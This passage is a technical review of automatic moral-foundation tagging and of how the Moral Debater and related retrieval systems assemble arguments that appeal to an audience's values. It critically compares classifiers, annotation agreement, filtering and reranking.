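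Later dictionaries mainly address the last of these problems. MFD 2.0 came out in 2019, and its creators recommended it for its better coverage but conceded that it measured the foundations no more validly than the original. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2021 draws on moral passages that more than 500 people marked in about 1,000 news articles. It gives each of its 3,270 words a probability for every foundation instead of assigning the word to one.

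Adding words to a word list does not settle what each word means in context. Chen and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on labelled tweets, news and Reddit comments to learn a weight for each MFD 2.0 word. For purity, "sacred" received a weight of 1.62, but "disease", which is on the purity list, received −0.47, meaning that its presence made a purity label less likely. This may be because most people who mention a disease are talking about medicine.

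When Kobbe and colleagues gave a classifier only word counts from the original dictionary, its average F1 on arguments was 0.12, which was worse than the 0.15 they got by assigning labels at random.

### Text that people have labelled

The alternative is to learn from examples, which requires text that people have already labelled. Four collections matter most here:

| Text | Size | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
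| Tweets on seven controversial subjects, such as the 2016 US election and #MeToo | 34,987 | At least three trained annotators per tweet |
| Reddit comments on politics and everyday morality | 17,886 | 27 trained students |
| News passages | About 34,000 | 854 crowdworkers |
| Arguments from online debates | 320 | Two researchers |

Only the last dataset consists of arguments. Kobbe and colleagues made it by adding moral labels to an existing corpus that covers 16 topics, with equal numbers of arguments for and against. Alshomary and colleagues, who tested their classifier on it, report that it contains 220 arguments. That is too few to train a classifier, so researchers use it for testing.

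The two annotators often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The last column of the next table gives the F1 score one annotator would get as a tagger if the other's labels were taken as correct. This equals 2*b*/(2*b* + *d*), where *b* is the number of arguments that both annotators labelled with the foundation and *d* is the number that only one did.

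| Foundation | Both said yes | Only one said yes | Neither | κ | F1 of one annotator against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60 | 73 | 187 | .47 | .62 |
| Fairness | 16 | 37 | 267 | .41 | .46 |
| Loyalty | 10 | 16 | 294 | .53 | .56 |
| Authority | 12 | 34 | 274 | .36 | .41 |
| Purity | 13 | 50 | 257 | .28 | .34 |

The average of the last column is 0.48. For every foundation, the annotators disagreed on more arguments than they both said yes to. Agreement on the tweets was also low, with kappas between 0.24 and 0.46 (using a version of kappa for more than two annotators).

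### From tweets to arguments

Most trained taggers of this period start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its words in context, and a final layer converts this list into a score between 0 and 1 for each moral foundation. Training adjusts the whole network to bring these scores closer to the human labels. The program then assigns every label whose score passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Unlike a word list, such a model can in principle distinguish "fair" meaning "just" from "fair" meaning a festival.

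Kobbe and colleagues trained BERT on the tweets and tested it on tweets about an unseen subject and on the arguments. For the first test, they trained it on six of the seven subjects and tested it on the seventh. They did this partly because the tweets contain many near-copies, including 96 of "homosexuality is a sin", which a random split would have put in both the training and the test data. The average F1 was 0.45 on the unseen subject but only 0.31 on the arguments. Scores for care and fairness stayed about as high, but loyalty fell from 0.44 to 0.14 and purity from 0.36 to 0.21. These drops matter because loyalty and purity, along with authority, are the foundations a system most needs for readers whom the usual arguments don't persuade.

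### The Moral Debater's classifier

Alshomary and colleagues wanted training data that consisted of arguments, and nobody had labelled enough of them. They used distant supervision, which means deriving labels from some other resource instead of asking people to read each text. It took four steps:

1. They started from a collection of short argumentative Reddit texts on eight topics. Software had already marked the aspects each text discusses, such as "respect" or "obedience" in a text about uniforms.
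2. They looked up each aspect in a lexicon, by Ioana Hulpuș and colleagues, that connects moral foundations to Wikipedia concepts.
3. They gave each text the foundations of its aspects and dropped texts whose aspects had no match.
4. They balanced the data across the five foundations, which left 230,000 texts. Six topics served for training, and cloning and school uniforms for validation.

The lexicon was itself built partly automatically. Kobbe explains that its makers linked the entries of the Moral Foundations Dictionary to concepts in large knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts and the relations between them. A variant of Google's PageRank algorithm then scored the other concepts by how closely they connect to the linked ones. Because the labels derive from the old word list, they share some of its weaknesses. For example, the text "Abortion isn't murder because abortion is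 legal" has the label "care", presumably because it contains the word "murder", though its argument is about the law.

Moral labels also vary by topic. Authority accounts for 54% of the moral labels on marijuana legalization and 2% of those on nuclear energy. Legal vocabulary probably explains much of this difference, and a classifier trained on such data may learn to treat any talk of law as an appeal to authority.

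Two of the authors checked 100 of the labels. At least one of them judged the label correct in 77 cases, and both did in 44. They agreed on 67 labels, including the 23 that both rejected. If each accepted the same share of labels (60.5%), they would agree 52% of the time by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.31, close to the 0.32 that Alshomary and colleagues report. About a quarter of the training labels are wrong if one checker's approval is enough to count a label as correct, and just over half are wrong if both must approve.

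Noisy labels can still train a useful classifier if the errors are random, because the classifier learns only the patterns that are consistent across many examples. But if a word list makes the same errors every time, the classifier will learn those errors too.

Alshomary and colleagues trained six BERT models on different random samples of 50,000 texts and averaged their scores on Kobbe and colleagues' arguments. They compared the result with a word-counting program and with a BERT model trained on the tweets. The word counter gave most arguments nearly every label, so it had high recall and little value. The two trained classifiers differed in a more interesting way:

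| Foundation | Tweet-trained: precision | Recall | F1 | Moral Debater: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .74 | .38 | .50 | .54 | .56 | .52 |
| Fairness | .47 | .35 | .40 | .31 | .55 | .37 |
| Loyalty | .50 | .10 | .16 | .21 | .54 | .28 |
| Authority | .43 | .09 | .14 | .23 | .74 | .34 |
| Purity | .56 | .13 | .21 | .46 | .48 | .46 |
| Average | .54 | .21 | .28 | .35 | .57 | .40 |

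The Moral Debater's classifier scores higher on average because it finds far more of the true labels, though the labels the tweet-trained model assigns are more often correct. The tweet-trained model's authority labels are nearly twice as precise as the Moral Debater's, but it misses 91% of the arguments that appeal to authority.

The authority row shows what an F1 in this range means in practice. With precision 0.23 and recall 0.74,

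F1 = (2 × 0.23 × 0.74)/(0.23 + 0.74) = 0.35

The published figure is 0.34, probably because it averages the F1 scores of six models. A precision of 0.23 means that about three in four authority labels are wrong. In the full corpus, at least one annotator saw authority in 46 of the 320 arguments. A tagger with these rates would find 34 of them but would label about 148 arguments as authority, nearly half the corpus. Arguments picked at random would appeal to authority 14% of the time, so picking by label improves the odds, though not by much.

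These figures are for whole arguments, which receive every label that any of their sentences receives. The Moral Debater works with single sentences, for which Alshomary and colleagues give no scores. If the scores for single sentences are similar, a user who requests an argument for school uniforms that appeals to authority will get one built mostly from sentences that do not appeal to authority.

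### Why more examples may not help

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, found that a larger training set did little to improve BERT's accuracy at identifying moral foundations. They increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000, using two large collections, one about everyday situations and one about exchanges with chatbots. Accuracy did not improve at all for the everyday situations and improved only slightly for the chatbot exchanges. In comparison, accuracy on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative, rose steadily towards 100%.

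Their explanation is that texts labelled with the same moral foundation can have almost nothing in common. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled "authority" in the data. A language model learns to represent texts as similar when they use words in similar ways, and nothing in the wording of these two connects them. Positive film reviews, by contrast, share a lot of vocabulary. A classifier can memorise the two authority examples, but it will label a new situation correctly only if its training data included a very similar one.

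Inconsistent annotation could also explain the flat curve, because it stops accuracy on new examples from rising however much labelled data a model is trained on. Liu and colleagues show that the model could fit its training data, which rules out the explanation that the task was too hard to learn, but a large network can also fit inconsistent labels by memorising them. The experiment also used a small model from 2018, and its data contained no arguments. Still, Liu and colleagues' explanation fits what happened when the tweet-trained classifier was applied to debates.

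### Asking a language model

A large language model is trained on far more moral language than any labelled corpus contains, so it may not need labelled examples for this task. In their method, MoVa, Chen and colleagues give a model the text, name the five moral foundations with their opposites, and ask it to return a 1 or a 0 for each. To get a score instead of a yes or no, they compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two digits. If "1" had a probability of 0.70 and "0" had 0.30, the score is 0.70.

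Chen and colleagues got much better results by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, about all five foundations together than by asking about one at a time, as earlier researchers had. On Reddit comments, separate questions gave F1 scores of 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for purity, while the joint question gave 0.43 and 0.38. To find out why, they went back to separate questions but told the model what it had predicted for the other four foundations. This did about as well as the joint question. The foundations tend to occur together, so evidence that a text is about loyalty is also some evidence about authority.

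Adding definitions or worked examples to the joint question brought no significant improvement, and asking the model to give reasons first made its answers worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that judging whether a moral concern is relevant does not require step-by-step analysis. That may be true of this kind of model, but the result is weak evidence about newer models trained specifically to reason.

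The main advantage of prompting is on unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues compared MoVa with Mformer, a set of five classifiers that some of the same researchers had trained on the tweets, Reddit comments and news. Mformer did better on those three sources. MoVa did better on psychologists' short vignettes and two collections of moral rules of thumb, none of which Mformer had seen in training. MoVa had no significant advantage on arguments, which were also new to Mformer. Chen and colleagues think length may be the reason, since the arguments average about 70 words or word-pieces, several times the length of the other texts.

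Changing the list in the prompt extends the same approach to other theories of value. On a set of 503 American arguments labelled with 20 categories based on Schwartz's values, MoVa reached a macro F1 of 0.44, higher than a BERT model trained on that collection. A system built to argue against uniforms by appealing to self-direction could therefore use a tagger roughly as good as one for the moral foundations.

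### Current scores on arguments

*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, September 2026) reports a broader comparison and introduces CHARM, a tagger adapted from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. CHARM learns from moral labels, passages that people marked as the reason for a label, hate speech labels, and scores for seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping kin and returning favours. The comparison also includes MoralBERT, a BERT model trained on the tweets, and Qwen-32B, a larger open model that answers from a prompt.

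The next table compares their results on Kobbe and colleagues' arguments with those on the tweets. AUC is the chance that a tagger scores a text with the label higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Tagger | Method | F1, arguments | AUC, arguments | F1, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | Trained | .54 | .87 | .72 |
| Qwen-32B | Prompted | .52 | .72 | .47 |
| Mformer | Trained | .51 | .86 | .77 |
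| MoVa | Prompted | .49 | .87 | .57 |
| MoralBERT | Trained | .47 | .77 | .56 |

Guessing labels at random, at their true frequencies, would score an F1 of 0.20 on these arguments, so all five taggers do better than chance. But their ranking means little. When Fu and Rizoiu split the arguments into five parts and tested CHARM on each, its F1 averaged 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst taggers. The corpus has only 26 loyalty arguments, so a few decisions can change the average.

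Tagging has probably improved in the four years since the Moral Debater scored 0.40, but the one-third increase in scores isn't a reliable measure of how much. Fu and Rizoiu did not test that classifier, and they chose the best threshold for each label on separate validation data, whereas Alshomary and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. This difference matters when labels are rare. The better taggers' high AUC and middling F1 suggest that they rank arguments well but that a good cutoff is hard to set. A system that only needs the sentences about uniforms that appeal most strongly to authority depends on the ranking.

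Neither comparison covers the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-32B are small and old by current standards. A frontier model might do considerably better on arguments, though how much higher it could score also depends on the labels.

### Relevance is not appeal

Most taggers detect something slightly different from what argument generation requires, so even a perfect score on these tests would not make them fully suited to it. MoVa's prompt, for example, checks whether a text "involves" a moral foundation, but generation requires checking whether the argument depends on that foundation.

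The earlier example "Obedience to a head teacher is a poor reason to dress children alike" does involve authority, so labeling it authority is correct by the tagger's own standard. But the sentence rejects obedience as a reason, so a system that uses it in an argument appealing to authority makes a serious mistake. Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues ran MoVa on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. MoVa found the intended foundation for every item, but it also gave authority a score of 0.99 on a fairness item about how the government should make laws. That item calls for equal treatment and mentions the government only as the body that should provide it. The extra label disappeared when they reworded the item to refer to society instead.

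Separating virtue from vice does not solve this, even though an attack on obedience sounds like the negative side of authority. Neither label shows whether the writer accepts the value as a reason. "Pupils who flout the dress code undermine their teachers" describes a vice, but it appeals to authority as strongly as any praise of obedience would. The sentence about the head teacher uses the vocabulary of the virtue and makes no such appeal. Virtues and vices are also harder to detect than the foundations themselves. On a collection of tweets in four languages, CHARM's F1 was 0.59 for the five foundations and 0.47 for the ten virtues and vices.

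Unstated premises cause the opposite error, in which the tagger misses an appeal. "Pupils here have worn this blazer since 1920" contains none of the dictionary's words, and a tagger given only that sentence cannot determine whether it is meant as a reason to keep the blazer. Liu and colleagues found that BERT performed better on rules of thumb, which state the principle, than on situations described without it. Generated arguments may therefore be easier to tag than human ones, provided the generator states its moral premise.

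Sarcasm reverses the meaning of moral words. "How noble of the school to protect our children from the horror of coloured socks" uses the care word "protect" without making an argument about care. One of the worked examples that Chen and colleagues give their model is a Reddit comment about a French election debate, in which "evil" appears once in a denial and once in a mocking imitation. From this example, the model learns to label the comment as purity because evil "is linked to Degradation". It is hard to tell from published scores how often taggers fail on such text, because Chen and colleagues and Fu and Rizoiu break their results down by source and by foundation, not by tone.

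To check whether a sentence appeals to authority, a prompt can describe the conclusion to a language model, present the sentence, and ask whether a reader indifferent to authority would find the argument any weaker. Testing such a prompt would require a corpus whose annotators had answered the same question.

### Whether human disagreement sets a ceiling

Kobbe considers weak human agreement the main obstacle to reliable tagging, and the scores seem to support this. One annotator scored 0.48 against the other, and the best tagger now scores 0.54, so machines might appear to have already reached the human level.

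That comparison is unfair to the humans. When scoring taggers on this corpus, Kobbe counts a label as true if either annotator gave it, and the label frequencies that Fu and Rizoiu report match this rule. Under this rule, an annotator never assigns a wrong label and misses only those that the other annotator alone assigned. For authority, if the 34 split cases divide evenly, each annotator has 29 of the 46 true labels, which gives a recall of 0.63, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. The same calculation gives an average F1 of 0.79 across all five foundations. That average overstates human performance because each annotator helped define the true labels, and a third person would score lower. The human level on this corpus is somewhere between 0.48 and 0.79, and measuring it would require a third annotator.

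Disagreement among annotators limits a tagger's measured accuracy, but how firm that limit is depends on why they disagree. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which more annotators per text would average out. A tagger can even be right where the human labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships", which MoVa labelled as liberty and the annotators did not.

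Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. Kobbe proposes giving annotators a list of words that can signal a foundation and asking them to decide whether each word does so in its context. This method raised agreement among annotators of causal language. For moral appeals, it would exclude arguments that contain no listed word, such as the one about the blazer. Agreement would rise partly because annotators no longer had to judge the hard cases.

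The remaining disagreement may arise because readers with different values see different appeals in the same sentence. Kobbe and colleagues warn that annotators' own beliefs may influence their labels. If so, no single label is correct, and a tagger trained on majority votes predicts how a typical annotator would read a sentence. A system that addresses a particular audience needs the label that audience would give. To predict how a particular parent would read the line about the blazer, researchers would need labels from people whose own values they had also measured.

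## Retrieving, filtering and ranking sentences by moral appeal

A program that can tag sentences by moral value can assemble an argument from existing text. It searches a large collection of text for sentences on the topic, keeps those that appeal to the chosen values, and arranges them in paragraphs. Alshomary and colleagues' Moral Debater does this, using Project Debater, the IBM system it extends, for most of the work.

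### Project Debater

IBM started Project Debater in 2012, aiming to debate a champion in public. In February 2019 the system argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities debating championships. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes two main sources for its speeches. One is an archive of about 400 million newspaper articles, which the software splits into sentences and indexes by their words and by the concepts, people and organisations they mention. The other is a smaller stock of general arguments that people wrote or edited by hand, such as the warning that a ban may create a black market, which suits many debates about bans. Over 78 test debates, the archive supplied 42% of the words and the general arguments 27%. The rest was rebuttal and stock phrases.

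The system searches the archive for claims and evidence. A claim is a concise statement that takes a clear side on the topic, such as "Uniforms reduce bullying." Evidence is a single sentence that supports or opposes a side by giving some indication that a belief is true, not just stating it. An example would be "A survey of 40 schools found less bullying after they introduced uniforms."

In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim, one of Project Debater's creators, says a piece of text has to be relevant, make an argument and support the side being argued. The Moral Debater also requires the text to appeal to the requested values.

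Crowd workers rated Project Debater's opening speeches well above those of the other automatic systems compared, including one based on the early language model GPT-2, and not far below those of expert human debaters. Alshomary and colleagues built on Project Debater because of this quality. If every argument is reasonably well made, differences in how readers respond are more likely to come from the values than from clumsy writing.

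### How the Moral Debater assembles an argument

The user supplies a topic, a stance and a set of foundations. Alshomary (2023), in *Audience-Aware Argument Generation*, writes this set as a list of five ones and zeros, so that [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] describes a reader who values care and fairness but not loyalty, authority or purity. The system then works through eight steps:

1. Four queries search the archive, and each returns 10,000 sentences of 6 to 60 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The first requires only that a sentence contain the topic. The second also requires a word that signals causation within 12 tokens of the topic, and the third requires both a causal word and a word that expresses sentiment. The fourth looks for evidence, using words such as "survey", "research" and "reports".
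2. The classifier gives each sentence every foundation whose probability exceeds 0.5.
3. The filter removes any sentence with no moral tag, and any sentence with a tag the user did not request.
4. Project Debater scores the remaining sentences as claims and as evidence. A sentence stays if its claim score exceeds 0.8 or its evidence score exceeds 0.6. The software then cuts each claim out of the sentence around it.
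5. A stance classifier keeps only the claims and evidence on the requested side.
6. The software removes repeats.
7. It groups the remaining text by theme, names each theme after a Wikipedia article, and picks one claim to represent it.
8. It turns each group into a paragraph, adjusting pronouns and joining sentences, and adds an introduction that lists the themes.

The queries return at most 40,000 sentences. The number of distinct sentences is smaller, because any sentence that matches the third query also matches the second.

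The classifier tags a whole sentence in step 2, but step 4 may keep only part of it, and no later step checks the values again. For example, the software might shorten "Teachers who believe in discipline say that uniforms save money" to "uniforms save money", which appeals to thrift and not to authority.

Stance detection comes after tagging, so it catches some moral errors by accident. For example, "Obedience to a head teacher is a poor reason to dress children alike" mentions authority only to reject it. If the user wants an authority argument for uniforms, step 5 removes the sentence because it opposes them. But if the user wants an authority argument against uniforms, the sentence has the right tag and stance, so it can pass every test even though it attacks the value it should appeal to.

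### What the arguments look like

Alshomary and colleagues generated arguments on ten popular topics from a debating website. For each side of each topic, they made one binding argument by requesting loyalty, authority and purity, one individualizing argument by requesting care and fairness, and one uncontrolled argument without the moral filter. This gave 60 arguments, 20 of each type.

The arguments read rather like a summary of press cuttings. The binding argument against globalization begins "The crowd raised four issues, explaining its views" and has paragraphs on nation states, poverty, pollution and culture. The paragraph on culture includes the claim that globalization "has destabilized previously immutable social institutions" and weakened old traditions, which is a clear appeal to authority. The paragraph on poverty, however, is about harm to poor countries and people on the margins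 of society, and would fit better in an argument from care or fairness.

The three versions also overlap. The individualizing and uncontrolled arguments both contain the objection that globalization "harms indigenous people groups while multinational corporations profit from it". The uncontrolled argument also shares several sentences with the binding one, including a warning that globalization threatens national identity. Such overlap is expected because all three come from the same archive, but it reduces the contrast between them.

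Some sentences do not belong in the arguments that contain them. The individualizing argument against globalization includes the claim that globalization is making nearly all poor countries richer, which supports the other side. The binding argument for legal prostitution has a paragraph on drugs, in which Mick Jagger calls for their legalisation on the Isle of Man. The same argument opens with the statement that prostitution is legal and regulated in the Netherlands. That sentence may have passed as a binding appeal because it uses legal vocabulary, but it gives no reason to respect any authority.

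### How far the filter controlled the values

Two of the researchers read all 60 arguments and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Type of argument | Argumentativeness | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Individualizing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Uncontrolled | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The researchers conclude that the moral filter did not notably reduce quality. That is a fair reading, although the binding arguments scored 0.3 points lower than the uncontrolled ones on both argumentativeness and relevance. With only 20 arguments of each type, the difference could be due to chance, or the system may have had fewer good binding sentences to choose from.

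While reading, the same two researchers marked each span of text that they thought reflected a foundation. The next table gives the share of marked spans for each foundation, with totals added for the two groups.

| Type of argument | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Care and fairness | Binding foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 16% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 9% | 33% | 66% |
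| Individualizing | 17% | 36% | 6% | 35% | 6% | 53% | 47% |
| Uncontrolled | 11% | 21% | 4% | 54% | 10% | 32% | 68% |

Requesting care and fairness raised the combined share of these two foundations from 32% in the uncontrolled arguments to 53% in the individualizing ones. Most of the increase was in fairness, and most of the corresponding decrease was in authority.

Requesting the binding foundations did not raise their share, which was 66% in the binding arguments and 68% in the uncontrolled ones. Loyalty rose from 4% to 10%, but authority fell from 54% to 47%. Care was not requested but rose from 11% to 16%, almost as high as in the arguments meant to appeal to it.

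Alshomary and colleagues take the table as support for their method because the binding arguments contain more loyalty, authority and purity than the individualizing ones, by 19 percentage points. But all of that difference comes from the individualizing request, which a comparison of only the two framed versions would not show.

Even where the filter worked, spans from unrequested foundations still made up 47% of the spans in the individualizing arguments and 33% in the binding ones. For a reader who cares only about fairness, nearly two thirds of the moral content in an "individualizing" argument appealed to something else.

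The table gives shares, not totals, so the binding arguments may have contained more moral content overall than the uncontrolled ones, in the same proportions. The markers had also built the system, and moral labels are subjective. But if they were biased towards finding that the method worked, the binding result would be even weaker than it looks. If readers respond similarly to the binding and uncontrolled arguments, we can learn little from this about the power of loyalty, authority and purity, because the two types appealed to these foundations about equally often.

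### Why suitable sentences run out

A system that reuses text can only draw on sentences people have already written, and for some combinations of topic and moral foundation, few suitable ones exist. In the Reddit texts that Alshomary and colleagues used to train their classifier, authority is rare on nuclear energy, and purity accounts for only 5% of the moral labels on gun control. Newspapers may differ from Reddit, but probably not enough to make authority a common theme in articles about nuclear energy.

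Each filter reduces the number of usable sentences, as an invented example shows. Suppose the queries return 10,000 different sentences on a topic, and the classifier tags 200 of them (2%) with authority alone. If one in five of these passes the claim or evidence threshold, 40 remain. If half of those are on the wrong side and half of the rest are redundant, ten are left, slightly fewer than the published sample arguments contain. If three in four authority tags are wrong, as they were when the researchers tested the classifier on whole arguments, only two or three of the ten appeal to authority.

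Requesting three foundations at once relieves the shortage, but the most common foundation can then fill the argument, because the filter accepts any sentence with at least one of the three tags. For example, a parent who values purity and receives a binding argument about uniforms may get several paragraphs on discipline.

The filter also discards many good sentences because it removes anything with an unrequested tag. Alshomary and colleagues tested the classifier on 220 debate arguments. If its precision and recall were the same on the full corpus of 320, it would add a false authority tag to about 42% of arguments that don't appeal to authority, a false loyalty tag to 18% of those that don't appeal to loyalty, and a false purity tag to 14% of those that don't appeal to purity. If these errors were independent, about 59% of the arguments that appeal only to care or fairness would get at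 least one of these false tags, and the filter would discard them all when the request was for care and fairness. The loss is probably smaller for single sentences, which contain fewer words that could mislead the classifier.

The limit of 10,000 sentences per query makes the shortage worse because the system applies it before classifying sentences by moral value. If the archive contains 100,000 sentences about nuclear energy, the search may miss most of the authority appeals, and no later step can recover them. Alshomary and colleagues would have preferred to tag sentences when the archive was indexed, so that a query could filter for authority directly, but they could access Project Debater only through a fixed interface. Tagging the archive would also have required running the classifier on billions of sentences, though only once.

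The Moral Debater's queries also match only the topic's own keywords. Project Debater can expand a topic to related concepts, so that a debate on the two-party system also draws on arguments about multi-party systems. The Moral Debater omits this step to keep its results relevant. A search on school uniforms would therefore miss "Pupils here have worn this blazer since 1920", which doesn't mention uniforms. It may miss moral arguments more often than practical ones if people who appeal to custom or loyalty tend to talk about the blazer, the badge and the school's history.

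Alshomary acknowledges that the archive may not cover a very specific topic. For example, newspapers have discussed school uniforms for decades but are unlikely to have covered one school's plan to replace its ties.

### How errors compound

Each step makes mistakes, and a sentence has to get through all of them. Suppose that among the sentences in a finished argument, 90% are on topic, 90% make an argument, 90% are on the right side and 50% appeal to a requested value. If the errors are independent, the share that is right on all four counts is

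0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36

These illustrative numbers show that a weak moral classifier can keep the result low even when the other three components are good. Improving any one of the other three to 100% would raise the result only to 0.41, while improving the moral classifier to 90% would raise it to 0.66.

Raising the thresholds makes each remaining sentence more likely to be right but leaves fewer of them. Slonim and colleagues found this problem in Project Debater, even without a moral filter. In their analysis of 36 debates, the system spoke an average of 1,496 words in the debates that evaluators rated highly and 793 in those they rated poorly. The gap was largest for text from the archive, and the researchers attribute it partly to strict thresholds, which discard relevant material along with errors.

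They also distinguish local errors, which spoil one sentence, from errors that recur throughout a speech. Almost every debate had some local errors, such as a sentence arguing for the wrong side, but only the poorly rated debates had recurring ones. In a debate on artificial insemination, for instance, the system included arguments about livestock. Grouping sentences by theme can make local errors worse, because a few stray sentences on the same subject become a paragraph with its own heading. This may be how drugs became one of the four main issues in the argument about prostitution.

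### Reranking instead of filtering

The published Moral Debater filters by moral tag and does not rerank. Reranking would keep every sentence and sort the list by a score that combines relevance with moral appeal:

score = relevance + *λ* × moral match

Here relevance measures how well the sentence fits the topic, and moral match measures how strongly it appeals to the requested values. Both run from 0 to 1. The weight *λ* (lambda) sets how much moral match counts in the ranking, from not at all when *λ* is 0 to so much that relevance hardly matters when *λ* is very large.

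For a single foundation, the moral match can be the probability that the classifier assigns to it. For several, it can be the average of their probabilities, weighted by the reader's questionnaire scores. The weights preserve differences in degree that a list of ones and zeros loses. A reader who ranks authority far above loyalty would see mostly authority arguments, with loyalty arguments lower down.

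Suppose a user asks for an authority argument for school uniforms, and the search returns five sentences. The scores are invented, and *λ* is 1.

| | Sentence | Relevance | Authority | Other tag above 0.5 | Filter | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uniforms teach pupils to respect their teachers. | 0.80 | 0.90 | None | Keeps | 1.70 | 1 |
| B | Uniforms uphold a custom that parents and grandparents followed. | 0.60 | 0.70 | None | Keeps | 1.30 | 3 |
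| C | Uniforms help teachers keep order and protect poor pupils from bullies. | 0.85 | 0.80 | Care | Removes | 1.65 | 2 |
| D | Uniforms save families a decision every morning. | 0.95 | 0.05 | None | Removes | 1.00 | 4 |
| E | Uniforms stop rich pupils from buying a higher standing. | 0.70 | 0.10 | Fairness | Removes | 0.80 | 5 |

If the argument has room for two sentences, filtering selects A and B, while reranking selects A and C. Sentence C appeals to authority and is more relevant than B, so it is a good choice for most readers, but not for an experiment on authority alone, because any effect might come from its appeal to care. A designer who wants to avoid mixed appeals can subtract the highest probability among the values not requested from the moral match. If C's care probability is 0.85, its score falls to 0.80, and A and B lead again.

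If the classifier mistakenly gives A an authority probability of 0.45 instead of 0.90, the filter removes A, the best sentence, and leaves only B. In the ranking, A's score falls to 1.25, which puts it third, just behind B. The two-sentence argument then consists of C and B, both appeals to authority, and a three-sentence argument would also include A.

The classifier can also assign a false tag. If it gives D an authority probability of 0.60, the filter keeps D alongside A and B, although D is not about authority. In the ranking, D rises to 1.55 and overtakes B, but A and C still take the two places. With a probability of 0.80, D would score 1.75 and come first. Reranking therefore reduces the effect of small errors but does not protect against confident ones, especially when the sentence is highly relevant.

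Reranking suits existing taggers because it needs only the order of the arguments. In the previous section's comparisons, the better taggers got that order roughly right, but it was hard to choose a good cutoff. A filter depends on the cutoff, so if it is set at 0.5, a change in score from 0.51 to 0.49 can remove a sentence completely.

It does require someone to choose *λ*. For B to rank above D in the original example, *λ* must satisfy

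0.60 + 0.70*λ* > 0.95 + 0.05*λ*

which means that *λ* must be greater than about 0.54. Nothing in the formula determines whether B should rank above D. That depends on whether the reader would find a slightly off-topic appeal to custom more persuasive than a practical point about mornings, and only data from readers can settle it.

Filtering and reranking also fail differently when no suitable sentence exists. If a user requests an authority argument on nuclear energy, a filter may return nothing, which at least alerts the user to a problem. A reranker always returns something, and the user may not notice that the top sentences have no moral appeal. A sensible design would rank by moral match but warn the user when even the best match is low. It would still filter by stance, because moral appeal can't make up for arguing the wrong side.

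### Retrieval that takes the audience into account

Argument search engines have mostly ranked results by relevance, as *PerSphere* (2024) notes. *Overview of PerpectiveArg2024* (Falk, Waldis and Gurevych, 2024) describes the largest test of ranking for a particular audience, a competition on "perspective argument retrieval". The competition used about 41,000 arguments that some 3,800 Swiss politicians had written in German, French and Italian for a voting advice website. Each politician had a profile with traits such as age, gender, political attitude and the issues most important to them.

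The competition had three conditions. In the first, systems had to find arguments on a given political issue. In the second, they had to find arguments on the issue by politicians with a given trait, and could see the politicians' profiles. In the third, they had to do the same using only the text of the arguments. The competition's website, Perspective Argument Retrieval (2024), gives an example of the third condition in which the query is for a liberal view of a sugar tax. A correct result is an argument that eating is an individual decision and needs no nanny state.

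The main measure was nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant arguments are nearer the top of the list. The next table shows interim results from the website. The baseline ranks arguments by their similarity to the query, using a standard language model not trained for the task.

| Condition | 2019 election: best team | Baseline | 2023 election: best team | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
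| Issue only | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.885 | 0.855 |
| Issue and trait, profiles visible | 0.821 | 0.211 | 0.742 | 0.148 |
| Issue and trait, text only | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.135 | 0.136 |

When the profiles were visible, the best teams did far better than the baseline. But most teams achieved this by discarding every argument whose author's profile lacked the trait, which requires no understanding of the argument. When teams had only the text, none did meaningfully better than the baseline in these rounds. In the final results, averaged over all conditions and test sets, the winning team scored 0.707 and the baseline 0.445.

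The second-place team, Sövereign, scored 0.632 with a method close to the formula above. It trained a classifier to predict whether an argument was relevant, using three numbers: the argument's similarity to the query, how well it matched the requested trait, and a score for topic frequency. Such a classifier learns a weight for each number, so the equivalent of *λ* comes from the data. The team also instructed a language model to score the top 50 arguments for each query, taking into account whether the trait matched.

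The text-only task was harder than moral tagging and different in kind, so its discouraging results may not carry over to value-based reranking. An argument counted as correct if its author had the queried trait, whatever the argument appealed to. A conservative politician's argument that uniforms save money would count as correct for a conservative query, although nothing in the argument reflects conservative values. Falk and colleagues conclude from the teams' analyses that the groups differed more in style than in content. A moral tagger only has to recognise an appeal that is in the text. Testing one properly would require moral labels for the same arguments.

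In another part of the competition, the organisers gave 22 crowd workers 20 arguments on each of 27 issues and asked them to select the ones they found relevant. People tended to select arguments by politicians who shared their political attitude and considered the same issues important, while age and religious denomination made no such difference. This result is more encouraging, though tentative with so few people. It suggests that a reader's values are a better basis than demographics for ranking arguments.

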